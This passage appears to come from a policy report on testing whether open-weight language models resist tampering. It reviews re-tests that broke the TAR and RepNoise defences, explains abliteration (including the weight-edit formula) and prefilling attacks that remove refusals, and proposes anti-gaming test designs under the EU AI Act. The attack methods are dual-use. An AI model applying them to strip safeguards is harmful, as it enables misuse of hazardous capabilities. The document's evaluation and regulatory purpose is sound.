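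Part of this gap may come from the units, since ten thousand examples make 2,500 steps in batches of four but only 156 in batches of 64. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes it look more exact than it is. But some teams made their claims in steps from the start. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), withstood up to 5,000 steps. The abstract of the later conference version claims only hundreds.

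In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, but the team that built the models also ran the attacks. The result should count as a developer's claim until an outside laboratory repeats it.

### Two defences tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the best-documented re-tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the released weights of two defended models only by fine-tuning, which both defences were said to resist. One defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. The other, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise so that the model keeps refusing them.

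The table shows how small changes to the setup altered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where the undefended model scored about 71%.

| Change | Defence | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training data and run five times | RepNoise | Over 90% refusals after up to 10,000 harmful examples | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
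| Run five times with different seeds | TAR | Two attacks failed, a third reached about 45% | The best run of each attack exceeded 60% |
| Use a standard training program | Both | Each team used its own program | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Raise the learning rate gradually over 100 steps, then lower it | TAR | With a 30-step rise and then a constant rate, results varied widely and the attack sometimes failed | The attack succeeded consistently |
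| Use the chat format and read the whole answer | TAR, first version | About 25% before any attack | Above 45% before any attack |

Qi and colleagues traced some of these reversals to their causes. TAR made the gradients extremely large in the first few steps of an attack, so the first updates probably wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with a very low learning rate avoided this, and the loss then fell smoothly with no extra computation. The RepNoise team's training program mistakenly computed the loss on every token, including the padding added to make all the examples in a batch the same length, whereas the standard program trained only on the answers.

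Tamirisa and colleagues also hid a weakness in TAR by reporting the average result of 28 attacks. Twenty of the attacks used the same biology text with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which broke the defence. The average depends on how many weak attacks are included, but an attacker needs only the strongest one.

### One token in the prompt

Many language models expect a special marker at the start of a text. Qi and colleagues scored the same models on WMDP-Bio with and without this marker, and with and without the chat format, by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. They did not retrain the models between tests. The columns give accuracy in per cent.

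| Model | Plain text | Chat format | Plain text with start marker | Chat format with start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.1 | 56.5 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| TAR, first version | 24.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| TAR, second version | 28.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

The gap between the undefended model and the first version of TAR shrinks from 47 points in the first column to 15 in the last, so a tester can't assume that a formatting choice affects all models equally and cancels out when they are compared.

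The TAR team had meanwhile found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the first version's general abilities, and it released the second version. This version resisted the formatting changes but was badly damaged. It solved 4.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for the undefended model. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks it scored 24.9 per cent without the start marker and 0.2 per cent with it, while the undefended model scored about 55 per cent either way. A laboratory checking whether a candidate is too damaged to test could therefore get a different answer depending on whether it includes this one token.

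### What later work has confirmed

Qi and colleagues re-tested only two defences, but later experiments had similar results. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues broke TAR just by raising the learning rate. In the extended version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences from published work, applied each to three models and ran a full search for the strongest attack on each of the 21 resulting models. No defence withstood the whole set of attacks without a large loss of general ability. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

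Some of the original claims had a basis. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. One of them, Booster, then cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned version scored at least 0.82. Booster worked as designed against a weak attack, and a claim limited to such an attack would have been true.

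Rebuilding published methods was also difficult. RSN-Tune, one of the seven defences, showed no clear benefit in either the team's version or the original code. Another, CTRL, ruined the model when trained for the 50 passes specified in its paper, so the team used five.

According to Casper and colleagues, no standard procedure for tampering tests exists yet. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

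### What to fix and what to average

Some variation comes from choices that a regulator can make once for all laboratories, but some would remain even if every laboratory followed the rules exactly.

| Source | How it can change the result | What the rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed and data order | The same attack on TAR failed in some runs and exceeded 60% in others | Require a set number of runs with different published seeds |
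| Training program | Errors in the loss or a missing warm-up weaken the attack | Supply one tested program and fix its version |
| Prompt format | The undefended model's score ranged from 50% to 73% | List several formats and score every model in all of them |
| Hardware | Chips round and add numbers in different orders, and long training can magnify the differences | Record the hardware and measure its effect in a trial |
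| Grader model | One grader gave an undefended model 0.85 for harmfulness, another gave it 0.76 | Store a copy of one grader whose weights are public |

Two laboratories that use the same seed, program and chips can get nearly identical runs, but both runs can contain the same error. The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the data, and when Qi and colleagues ran it that way they reproduced the published result. Any number of laboratories could have done the same and concluded that the defence worked, although an attacker who shuffled the data and tried five times could break it.

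Software can also remove randomness without anyone noticing. The TAR code specified shuffled data, but a library that prepared the data for several chips could replace the random order with a fixed one, or replace the user's seed with its own. Five runs with different seeds might then have been identical. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data before passing it to the library. A rule should require each laboratory to record the order of the training examples in each run, so that an inspector can check that the runs differed.

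Qi and colleagues advise testers to report the worst case over several seeds, since a defender cannot choose the attacker's seed. This is sound for security but can make laboratories disagree more often. Suppose an attack recovers a capability in one run out of five. If two laboratories each run it once, they will disagree 32 per cent of the time and both miss the capability 64 per cent of the time. If each runs it five times and reports the best run, they will disagree 44 per cent of the time, because each has about a two-in-three chance of seeing a success. With 14 runs each, they will disagree about 8 per cent of the time and both find the capability about 91 per cent of the time.

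The two parts of the pass rule need different summaries of these runs. A ceiling limits what an attacker could achieve, so the tester should compare it with the strongest of a fixed number of runs. That number has to be the same in every laboratory, because the best of 20 runs will usually beat the best of five. The comparison with the reference model should use averages, which become more stable as runs accumulate.

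Laboratories should score each model in every listed prompt format and keep the highest result, rather than use a single format. If the rule allowed only plain text without the start marker, every laboratory would have scored the first version of TAR at about 24 per cent and missed the knowledge that another format revealed. Keeping the highest result would raise that score to about 40 per cent. Qi and colleagues found 45 per cent or more when GPT-4o or a person read the model's full answers. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters is repeatable, but the tester should also read a sample of written answers to check for knowledge that the comparison missed.

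The choice of grader is another source of variation. Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness with a commercial OpenAI model that followed a written rubric, and again with a smaller open model trained to imitate such ratings. With the first grader, average harmfulness under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without a defence called CRL. With the second, CRL lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.70. Both graders ranked the models in broadly similar order, but a laboratory could report a small benefit or none, depending on which it used. A company can also change or withdraw a commercial model, so a stored open model is the better choice for an official test, even if it is a slightly worse judge.

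### A comparison trial

Written rules cannot cover every difference between laboratories. Chemists and engineers check a measurement method by sending the same samples to several laboratories and comparing the results. A regulator could do the same with models, sending each laboratory identical copies of the weights for a candidate, a reference model and a positive control.

The analysis treats each score as the sum of three parts:

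score = overall average + laboratory effect + run effect

The run effect varies each time a laboratory repeats the attack. The laboratory effect is the same across a laboratory's runs but differs between laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each attack a candidate and its reference four times, and the standard deviation between runs within a laboratory is 2 points. The scores below are invented.

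| Laboratory | Candidate, average (%) | Reference, average (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| B | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| C | 47 | 41 | 6 |
| D | 41 | 37 | 4 |
| E | 45 | 39 | 6 |

The variance of the candidate's five averages is 8.5. Some of this comes from the runs, because an average of four runs still varies. To find the variance between laboratories, the analyst subtracts that part:

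between-laboratory variance = 8.5 − 2²/4 = 7.5

The standard deviation between laboratories is therefore about 2.7 points, larger than the 2 points between runs. Two single runs should fall within 5.5 points of each other 95 per cent of the time if they come from the same laboratory, and within 9.4 points if they come from different ones. Extra runs help only a little, since even with unlimited runs the 95 per cent limit between two laboratories would be 7.6 points. With a ceiling of 44 per cent, laboratories A, B and D would pass this candidate on its average score, and C and E would fail it.

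The differences in the last column agree much better. Their variance is 1, whereas variation between runs alone would produce a variance of about 2, so there is no sign that the laboratories disagree about how far the candidate is ahead of its reference. Whatever made laboratory C's attack stronger helped it against both models, which is a good reason for every laboratory to run its own attack on the reference instead of using a published figure. The scores on different prompt formats show that such effects do not always cancel, so the trial has to measure the differences directly. If the differences vary between laboratories, the regulator should add that variance to the error in the pass rule.

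A trial in three stages would show where the disagreement comes from:

1. Every laboratory scores the same set of already attacked models. Any disagreement comes from the scoring.
2. Every laboratory runs the attack with the official program and scores the result. Additional disagreement comes from hardware and random variation in training.
3. Every laboratory writes its own program from the written rules. Additional disagreement shows where the rules are unclear.

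The third stage would probably have exposed the problems with padding and warm-up, since independent programmers are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If every laboratory uses the official program, their results can agree even when the program contains an error.

Five laboratories are enough to find large problems but too few to measure the variance well. With five, the true standard deviation of the laboratory averages could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With ten, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times. Computation is a small part of the cost. Sixty runs (four on each of three models in each of five laboratories) would cost about $1,600 to $6,100 in total if each cost as much as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

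### Positive and negative controls

A comparison trial shows how well laboratories agree at the time it is held, and controls check each later test. The reference model is the negative control, because it never had the capability. If it reaches parity much sooner than it did in the comparison trial, the recovery data may reveal the test answers. If a laboratory's attack fails to recover the capability hidden in the positive control, its run on the candidate is invalid and should not count as a pass or as an inconclusive result. The laboratory should find the fault and start again.

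A developer can build a positive control by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to use their full ability when given the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, as a tester would have to, and compared the result with the model's performance when it had the password. That performance gives the tester a known parity level without a separate unfiltered baseline.

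Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of the hidden skill was often enough to restore it fully. Training on one hidden skill could also restore others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When they had no good examples and could only score the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning still often recovered the skill, but less reliably. Tests may therefore be less reliable for abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples.

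These results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but they also mean that an ordinary password-locked model is an easy control. A laboratory with a mediocre attack could recover its hidden skill and still miss knowledge that a developer had suppressed more carefully. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made a model that was harder to unlock by combining the password with circuit breaking. Prompting recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the hidden skill on a programming task.

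A regulator should therefore use several controls of increasing difficulty. A password-locked model would catch gross errors, such as a training program that does not update the weights. A model treated with RMU would test whether the attack can undo ordinary unlearning, which Łucki and colleagues almost did by training on ten passages of general biology. The second version of TAR would be a demanding control, because an attack with too short a warm-up gives erratic results on it and sometimes fails, while a better attack consistently recovers most of the score. Its general abilities are damaged, so it is a poor example of a realistic candidate, but it is still a useful check on the training program. The regulator also needs a control whose hidden knowledge came from pretraining, because Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can actually erase facts planted by fine-tuning.

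The laboratory should use the same search and the same number of runs on the control as on the candidate. If its staff know which model is the control, they may keep adjusting the attack until it succeeds and then give the candidate only the standard effort. The regulator can prevent this by sending the models under code numbers and revealing which is which only after the laboratory submits its results.

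Passing a few controls is only modest evidence of skill. A laboratory that detects hidden capabilities just 37 per cent of the time would pass three independent controls in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 90 per cent of them, a laboratory would need to pass 29 controls in a row. No single test can include that many, but the regulator can add up each laboratory's results over the years and publish them.

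## Keeping developers from fitting models to the test

Two laboratories can reliably reach the same verdict only if they use the same recovery data, training program, settings and questions. But publishing all of these lets a developer run the official test in-house, adjust the model after each failure and submit the first version that passes. Such a model may withstand the attack used in the test but few others. Full secrecy would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't repeat the test, find its mistakes or challenge a verdict.

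### What a fixed driving cycle allowed

Car emissions regulators faced this problem in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured the emissions of new cars on standard driving cycles, which are fixed sequences of speeds and stops. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test and, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases.

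Volkswagen's software detected an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". Because the procedure was fixed and public, Volkswagen's engineers knew what a test looked like.

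Repeating the official emissions test on Volkswagen's cars would have given the same clean result every time. Doubts about the cars' emissions in use first came from a 2014 analysis by researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

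EPA kept the standard cycles and added tests that manufacturers could not predict. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Byron Bunker (2015) announced that the agency might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. He warned that this could slow certification and reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production cars on request. Daly and Krisher (2015), reporting for the Associated Press, described the change as adding road tests. When journalists asked for details, an EPA official named Grundler refused to give any, telling Good Morning America, "They don't need to know."

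The manufacturers still knew the emissions limits and the standard cycles, and they knew that the extra tests would stay within normal driving. Only the details of the extra tests were secret. A regulator of AI models could similarly publish part of its test and keep the rest secret.

The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its software detected the test and changed the car's behaviour, while a language model can pass unfairly without detecting the test if its developer has made it resistant only to the kind of attack the test uses. The developer may not intend to deceive, since ordinary tuning against a known test can have the same effect.

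### Tuning a defence against a known attack

Hossain and colleagues did openly what a developer could do in private with a published test when they tuned Booster and a version of TAR against their weakened attack, which had at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. They did this on each of three models:

1. They searched 40 settings of the weak attack on the undefended model and kept the strongest.
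2. They searched the settings of the defence, over 30 trials, for the version that left the model least harmful after that one attack.
3. They then searched again for the strongest weak attack and the strongest full-strength attack on the tuned model.

Booster adds a penalty during safety training to reduce how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker. Against the weak attack, it cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut the harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. The full-strength attack still defeated every tuned model.

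In five of the six combinations of defence and model, the tuned version also lost less general ability than the version with default settings. Booster, for instance, lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after. A developer who tuned in this way would do better on both the security score and the check for damaged models.

The third step matters most for the design of an official test. The weak attacker scored 0.07 after a new search, so Booster resisted attacks of that strength in general, not just those with one learning rate or batch size. A regulator who chose secret settings from the same weak range would probably have passed it too. The model failed only when the attack had more steps and more harmful data, so secrecy cannot make up for an attack that is too weak.

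The improvement on Llama-3-8B was modest, so tuning will not always work. But fitting to the test also seems to have happened in biology, where TAR withstood most of its own team's attacks before Qi and colleagues broke it.

Testing with a single attack can be misleading, even when done honestly. To confirm that they had rebuilt the defence CTRL correctly, Hossain and colleagues attacked a protected version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once, and harmfulness fell from 0.58 to 0.37. In their full set of searches on two closely related Llama models, average harmfulness under malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

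### Attacks that need no training

A developer who expects fine-tuning may leave a model open to attacks that involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this on two defences, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM makes harmful and harmless training pull the weights in opposite directions, so an attacker who fine-tunes a SEAM model on harmful text should ruin its general ability.

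Their first attack, prefilling, writes the opening words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone and lets the model continue. The second, abliteration, edits the weights to remove the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal. The team averaged a layer's activations over 128 harmful prompts, subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r. They then changed weight matrices in that layer:

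W′ = W(I − α r rᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and α sets the strength of the edit. When α = 1, the part of the input along r has no effect on the new matrix's output. The edit requires only the two sets of prompts, not gradients or training examples.

The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that a language model judged harmful. The three question sets are public collections of harmful requests.

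| Question set | Protection | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

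SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration. The attack also did little damage to the model, lowering its accuracy on a general-knowledge test only from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent.

The figures for TAR are less reliable. The paper's summary gives a success rate below 10 per cent before any attack, but the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29 per cent of the HarmBench requests. The paper also gives two different success rates for the full abliteration search against TAR on HarmBench, 33 per cent and 77 per cent. On BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded 26 per cent of the time in the main experiment and 83 per cent in a later one, which used a different judge and a separate set of requests. TAR resisted better than SEAM in both experiments, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

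The abliteration column also favours the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of the model, one for each layer at each of three values of α, and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. A real attacker would have to pick out the useful answer from among them. But when the team chose ten versions in advance by testing them on other requests, the attack kept 85 per cent of its success on average.

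In those smaller searches, the single best version of the attack chosen in advance succeeded 8 per cent of the time against SEAM on HarmBench, while the best five succeeded 90 per cent of the time. A regulator whose fixed test used only one version might have passed the model.

The strongest single attack also differed between models. On a small Qwen model protected by SEAM, prefilling succeeded 34 per cent of the time and abliteration 16 per cent. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, also protected by SEAM, prefilling succeeded 20 per cent of the time, abliteration 41 per cent, and the two combined 80 per cent. An official test that includes both attacks should also combine them.

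Kuo and colleagues then tried hardening models against abliteration by simulating the attack during training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of abliteration fell from 99 to 65 per cent, while that of fine-tuning stayed at about 77 per cent. If a test included only abliteration, this model would look much safer than before, although fine-tuning would still work about as well. Adding the same training to TAR lowered both rates, to 67 per cent for abliteration and 43 per cent for fine-tuning, so hardening against several attacks at once has some value.

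*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found similar weaknesses in three other models: one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. One attack combined hostile standing instructions with prefilling, and another removed the models' refusals by altering their internal representations. Both substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends testing at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release.

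All these experiments measured compliance rather than knowledge. But training-free attacks are well suited to a capability-recovery test because they give the model nothing to learn from. If a candidate's score on WMDP-Bio jumps from 26 to 50 per cent after an edit to its weights, the model already had the knowledge, and the tester can conclude this without a reference model. Łucki and colleagues found hidden knowledge in an RMU model in much this way. The same edit should not raise the score of a model that never learned the material, so an honest developer has no reason to object to it.

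### A published family of attacks and a secret draw

The most direct way to fit a model to the test is to train it to resist the published attack. The regulator can make this harder by publishing a family of attacks and keeping secret which ones it will use. The family would cover several types of attack, some of which involve no training, and a range for each setting, such as the learning rate, the length of the warm-up and the factor for rescaling weights. It would include attacks that use the full fine-tuning budget, because Booster's protection disappeared against a stronger attack.

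Suppose the developer has hardened its model so that only 10 per cent of the settings in the family still recover the capability. If the regulator publishes its list of 72 settings in advance, the developer can make sure that none of them works. If the regulator instead draws 72 settings at random and in secret, at least one will almost certainly work. If only 1 per cent of the settings in the family work, the draw will include one about 52 per cent of the time.

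Secrecy makes the test less repeatable in that last case, since two laboratories with separate draws would disagree about half the time. They should therefore use the same draw, which the regulator reveals after the verdict. A simple procedure lets outsiders check that the regulator drew fairly:

1. The regulator picks a long random number and publishes its cryptographic hash, which does not reveal the number.
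2. The developer submits the candidate, and the regulator records the hash of its weights.
3. The official program combines the random number with the hash of the weights and turns the result into a list of settings.
4. After the verdict, the regulator publishes the random number, so that anyone can check it against the first hash and generate the same list.

The developer cannot prepare for the list because it does not know the number. Fixing the number before seeing the weights also keeps the regulator from choosing harsher settings for a company it dislikes. The regulator still needs a new number for every test and a duty to reveal each one, or it could quietly discard a draw whose result it didn't want.

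A developer might still complain about failing on a setting it had never tried. Such a failure seems fair if the regulator published the family of settings long enough in advance, just as car manufacturers knew the extra tests would stay within normal driving. Failing a model on an attack outside the family, without warning, would be much harder to defend.

The training program should stay public. Qi and colleagues traced faults in the RepNoise and TAR experiments because they could examine the code, and similar faults in a secret program might go unnoticed for years.

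### A free-form attack by an independent team

A published family of attacks will omit any that its writers did not think of. SEAM's designers concentrated on fine-tuning, and an edit to the weights got past it. The regulator could therefore also commission an independent team to attack the candidate by any method within a stated budget of time and computing. The West Virginia researchers did something similar for car emissions when they looked beyond the official test.

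This is the least repeatable part of the scheme because the result depends on the team's skill and luck. Another team given the same month might find nothing. But repeating an attack is usually much easier than discovering it, so the regulator could count a success only if the team hands over a complete script and another laboratory uses it to recover the capability. If the team finds nothing, the regulator should treat that as weak evidence in the developer's favour, and give the most weight to such results from teams that have found hidden capabilities in positive controls.

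The developer should receive the script and have time to respond. Its best defence would be to run the same attack on the reference model. If the reference model gains the capability just as quickly, the attack added the capability rather than uncovering it. If the attack does uncover a capability, the regulator could reasonably block a release without treating the developer as dishonest, since the developer may not have known such an attack existed.

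### Sealed questions with a retirement date

A developer can also pass by removing only the facts in the test. The WMDP-Bio questions and the list of papers behind them are public. If a developer filtered those papers out of the training data and kept everything else on the subject, the model could score near chance and recover slowly, because it would lack the tested facts. However, it might still know a great deal of equally dangerous biology.

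The regulator can detect fitting to the test with an unpublished second set of questions on the same subjects. Suppose the candidate scores 27 per cent on 1,000 public questions and 42 per cent on 122 sealed ones (the number that Li and colleagues withheld). The sealed questions might be easier, so the tester also gives both sets to the unfiltered baseline, which scores 60 per cent on the public set and 58 per cent on the sealed set. The candidate does 15 points better on the sealed set and the baseline 2 points worse, a difference of 17 points. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 6.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 400 sealed questions, the standard error would fall to about 4 points.

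The regulator should keep part of the recovery data secret too, particularly the held-out facts that Deeb and Roger's method uses. A developer who knew which facts the tester would score could erase those and only suppress the rest.

A serious drawback of sealed questions is that outsiders cannot find the bad ones. O'Brien and colleagues could identify the shortcut questions in WMDP-Bio only because the set was public. With a sealed set, the regulator would have to look for such questions itself and pay outside experts to review the set in confidence. A developer who fails by a small margin should be able to ask one of those experts to check whether faulty questions decided the result.

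The questions may also leak during use. If a developer keeps its weights private and the laboratory sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The laboratory would have to run the model on its own computers or treat those questions as used up. Exact scores also reveal a little about the questions, because a developer who can submit many versions of a model can keep the changes that lower the score. The regulator can limit this by capping the number of submissions and reporting only the verdict until it retires the question set.

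Every sealed set should have a retirement date, after which the regulator publishes the full scores and the questions, unless they are hazardous. Outsiders can then check the old verdicts. Li and colleagues paid at least $48 for each WMDP question. At that price, 1,000 new questions every two years would cost about $50,000 each time.

A new question set may be harder or easier than the old one, which would make a fixed ceiling unfair. The regulator can measure the change by keeping copies of a few models and scoring them on both sets. If a stored model scores 62 per cent on the old set and 57 on the new one, the ceiling should probably come down too. The comparison between candidate and reference needs less adjustment because both answer the same questions. The regulator can also use the stored models to detect a leak. If recent candidates do much worse on the old set than on the new one,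 but the stored models do equally well on both, developers have probably seen the old questions.

### Checking the weights that people receive

The simplest way to cheat is to submit one model and release another. To prevent this, the regulator can publish the hash of the weights it tested, and anyone who downloads the model can compare it with the hash of their own copy. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It should also cover the tokenizer and the prompt format, since adding or omitting a single start marker can change the score.

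A hash shows only whether two files are identical. It changes if the developer stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, corrects a small error, or rescales them in a way that leaves every answer the same. A mismatch therefore means that the verdict does not cover that file, and is not evidence of cheating. The developer could list in advance every version it intends to release, and the laboratory could run the full test on the main version and a short attack on the others.

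Hashes are less useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because customers never see the weights. An inspector could compute the hash there, but would learn only which model the company was running that day.

The regulator can also test a model again after its release, much as EPA can ask for production cars to test. It would download the public copy and first repeat the original draw. If the results differ by more than is normal between laboratories, either the weights are different or one of the laboratories made a mistake, and the hash will usually show which. If the results agree within that range, the regulator makes a new draw. A model that passed the first draw and fails the second may have passed the first by luck.

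Finally, the regulator would try attacks invented since the release. If only these succeed, it would be unfair to penalise the developer for failing to predict them. The retest can still change what the developer may claim about the model, and the regulator can add the successful attacks to the family before testing the next candidate.

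## Writing the test into law and standards

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator most of the access that a capability-recovery test needs, but it does not define the test. The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 320 times the computation that trained each model in *Deep Ignorance*.

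Under Article 55, providers of models in the stricter group must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties are broad enough to cover a fine-tuning attack, but the article does not mention one. The evaluation duty also depends on standardised protocols, which, as Casper and colleagues observed in 2026, do not exist yet for this kind of test.

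A harmonised standard would fill the gap. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a provider who follows one complies with the matching duty. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission has not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. At that pace, a standard for general-purpose models requested now would arrive in about 2030.

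### The Code of Practice

Until then, the European Commission points providers to its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. Its safety chapter covers elicitation, or getting a model to show everything it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects people to use it. The examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, extra tools and more computation when the model answers.

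The Code comes close to requiring a fine-tuning attack on open-weight models. Anyone can fine-tune a model they have downloaded, so a provider who tests only with prompts has not matched what misusers can do. A provider could reply that fine-tuning is only an example and that other methods count as state of the art. The Code does not resolve this, because it sets no token budget, search rule or pass mark. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based a template for company safety frameworks partly on the Code. The template is similarly general, calling for state-of-the-art elicitation, reproducible results and safety margins.

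Even on the strictest reading, the Code covers only half of the test. It covers elicitation, which produces the score needed for a ceiling, but not the comparison with a reference model.

The Code's "safe reference model" is different from the reference model in a capability-recovery test, which was not trained on the hazardous data. A safe reference model is, roughly, an earlier model that has already met the Code's requirements, and its training data may have included extensive virology literature. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company need not bring in outside evaluators if it can show that its new model is "similarly safe" to such a model, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Showing this can also excuse the company from publishing summaries of its safety work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of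 Practice*.

Suppression lowers those scores. Suppose an older, weaker model scored 30 per cent on WMDP-Bio and passed its assessment. A much stronger model could score 27 per cent after unlearning and look similarly safe, then regain its knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning, as several models did when Che and colleagues attacked them. The Commission could close this gap by counting two models as similarly safe only if their scores are comparable after the same fine-tuning attack.

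The scientific community does not regard the test as finished either. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Its research priorities for AI safety include tests for deliberate retraining before a developer releases a model's weights, and tests to confirm that nobody can easily retrain unlearned knowledge back into a model.

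### What the Commission can now do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

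Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient to judge its compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Both grounds suit an investigation better than a routine test of every new model, so routine tests would have to come from the provider's own duties under Article 55.

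*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how such an evaluation works. It never mentions fine-tuning, but it allows the European Commission to demand a model's weights and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Someone with the weights can run the whole attack. The Commission can also order a provider to switch off any logging that might record the Commission's activity. This would let a laboratory test a model with sealed questions on the developer's servers without revealing the questions to the developer.

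The main gap is that the Commission can demand access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", but nothing in the text obliges a provider to train a second model for comparison. If the developer used unlearning, a court might or might not treat the copy from before unlearning as part of the model concerned. A provider that claims to have removed a capability should therefore have to supply the comparison as part of its evidence.

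Timing is the other difficulty. The Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can even stop a provider from placing a model on the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. For open-weight models, this is the most important power, but it works only if the Commission sees the test results before release. The Code lets companies submit their report on a new model as late as the day they place it on the market. A rule for open-weight models would therefore need a waiting period, perhaps 30 days, between the submission of the final weights and their publication.

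The time limits for fines leave the regulator time to repeat the test after a model's release. The Commission can fine a provider within five years of an infringement, and each request for access to evaluate the model restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. Under the Code, companies are already expected to keep their safety records for at least ten years. Those records should include the recovery curves so that the AI Office can reassess an old verdict.

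The AI Office could not test many models itself. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Soares also reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code, that X had signed only the safety chapter, and that Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, had not signed. Article 55 still applies to companies that refuse to sign, but they can argue for their own method of compliance.

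### State law in America

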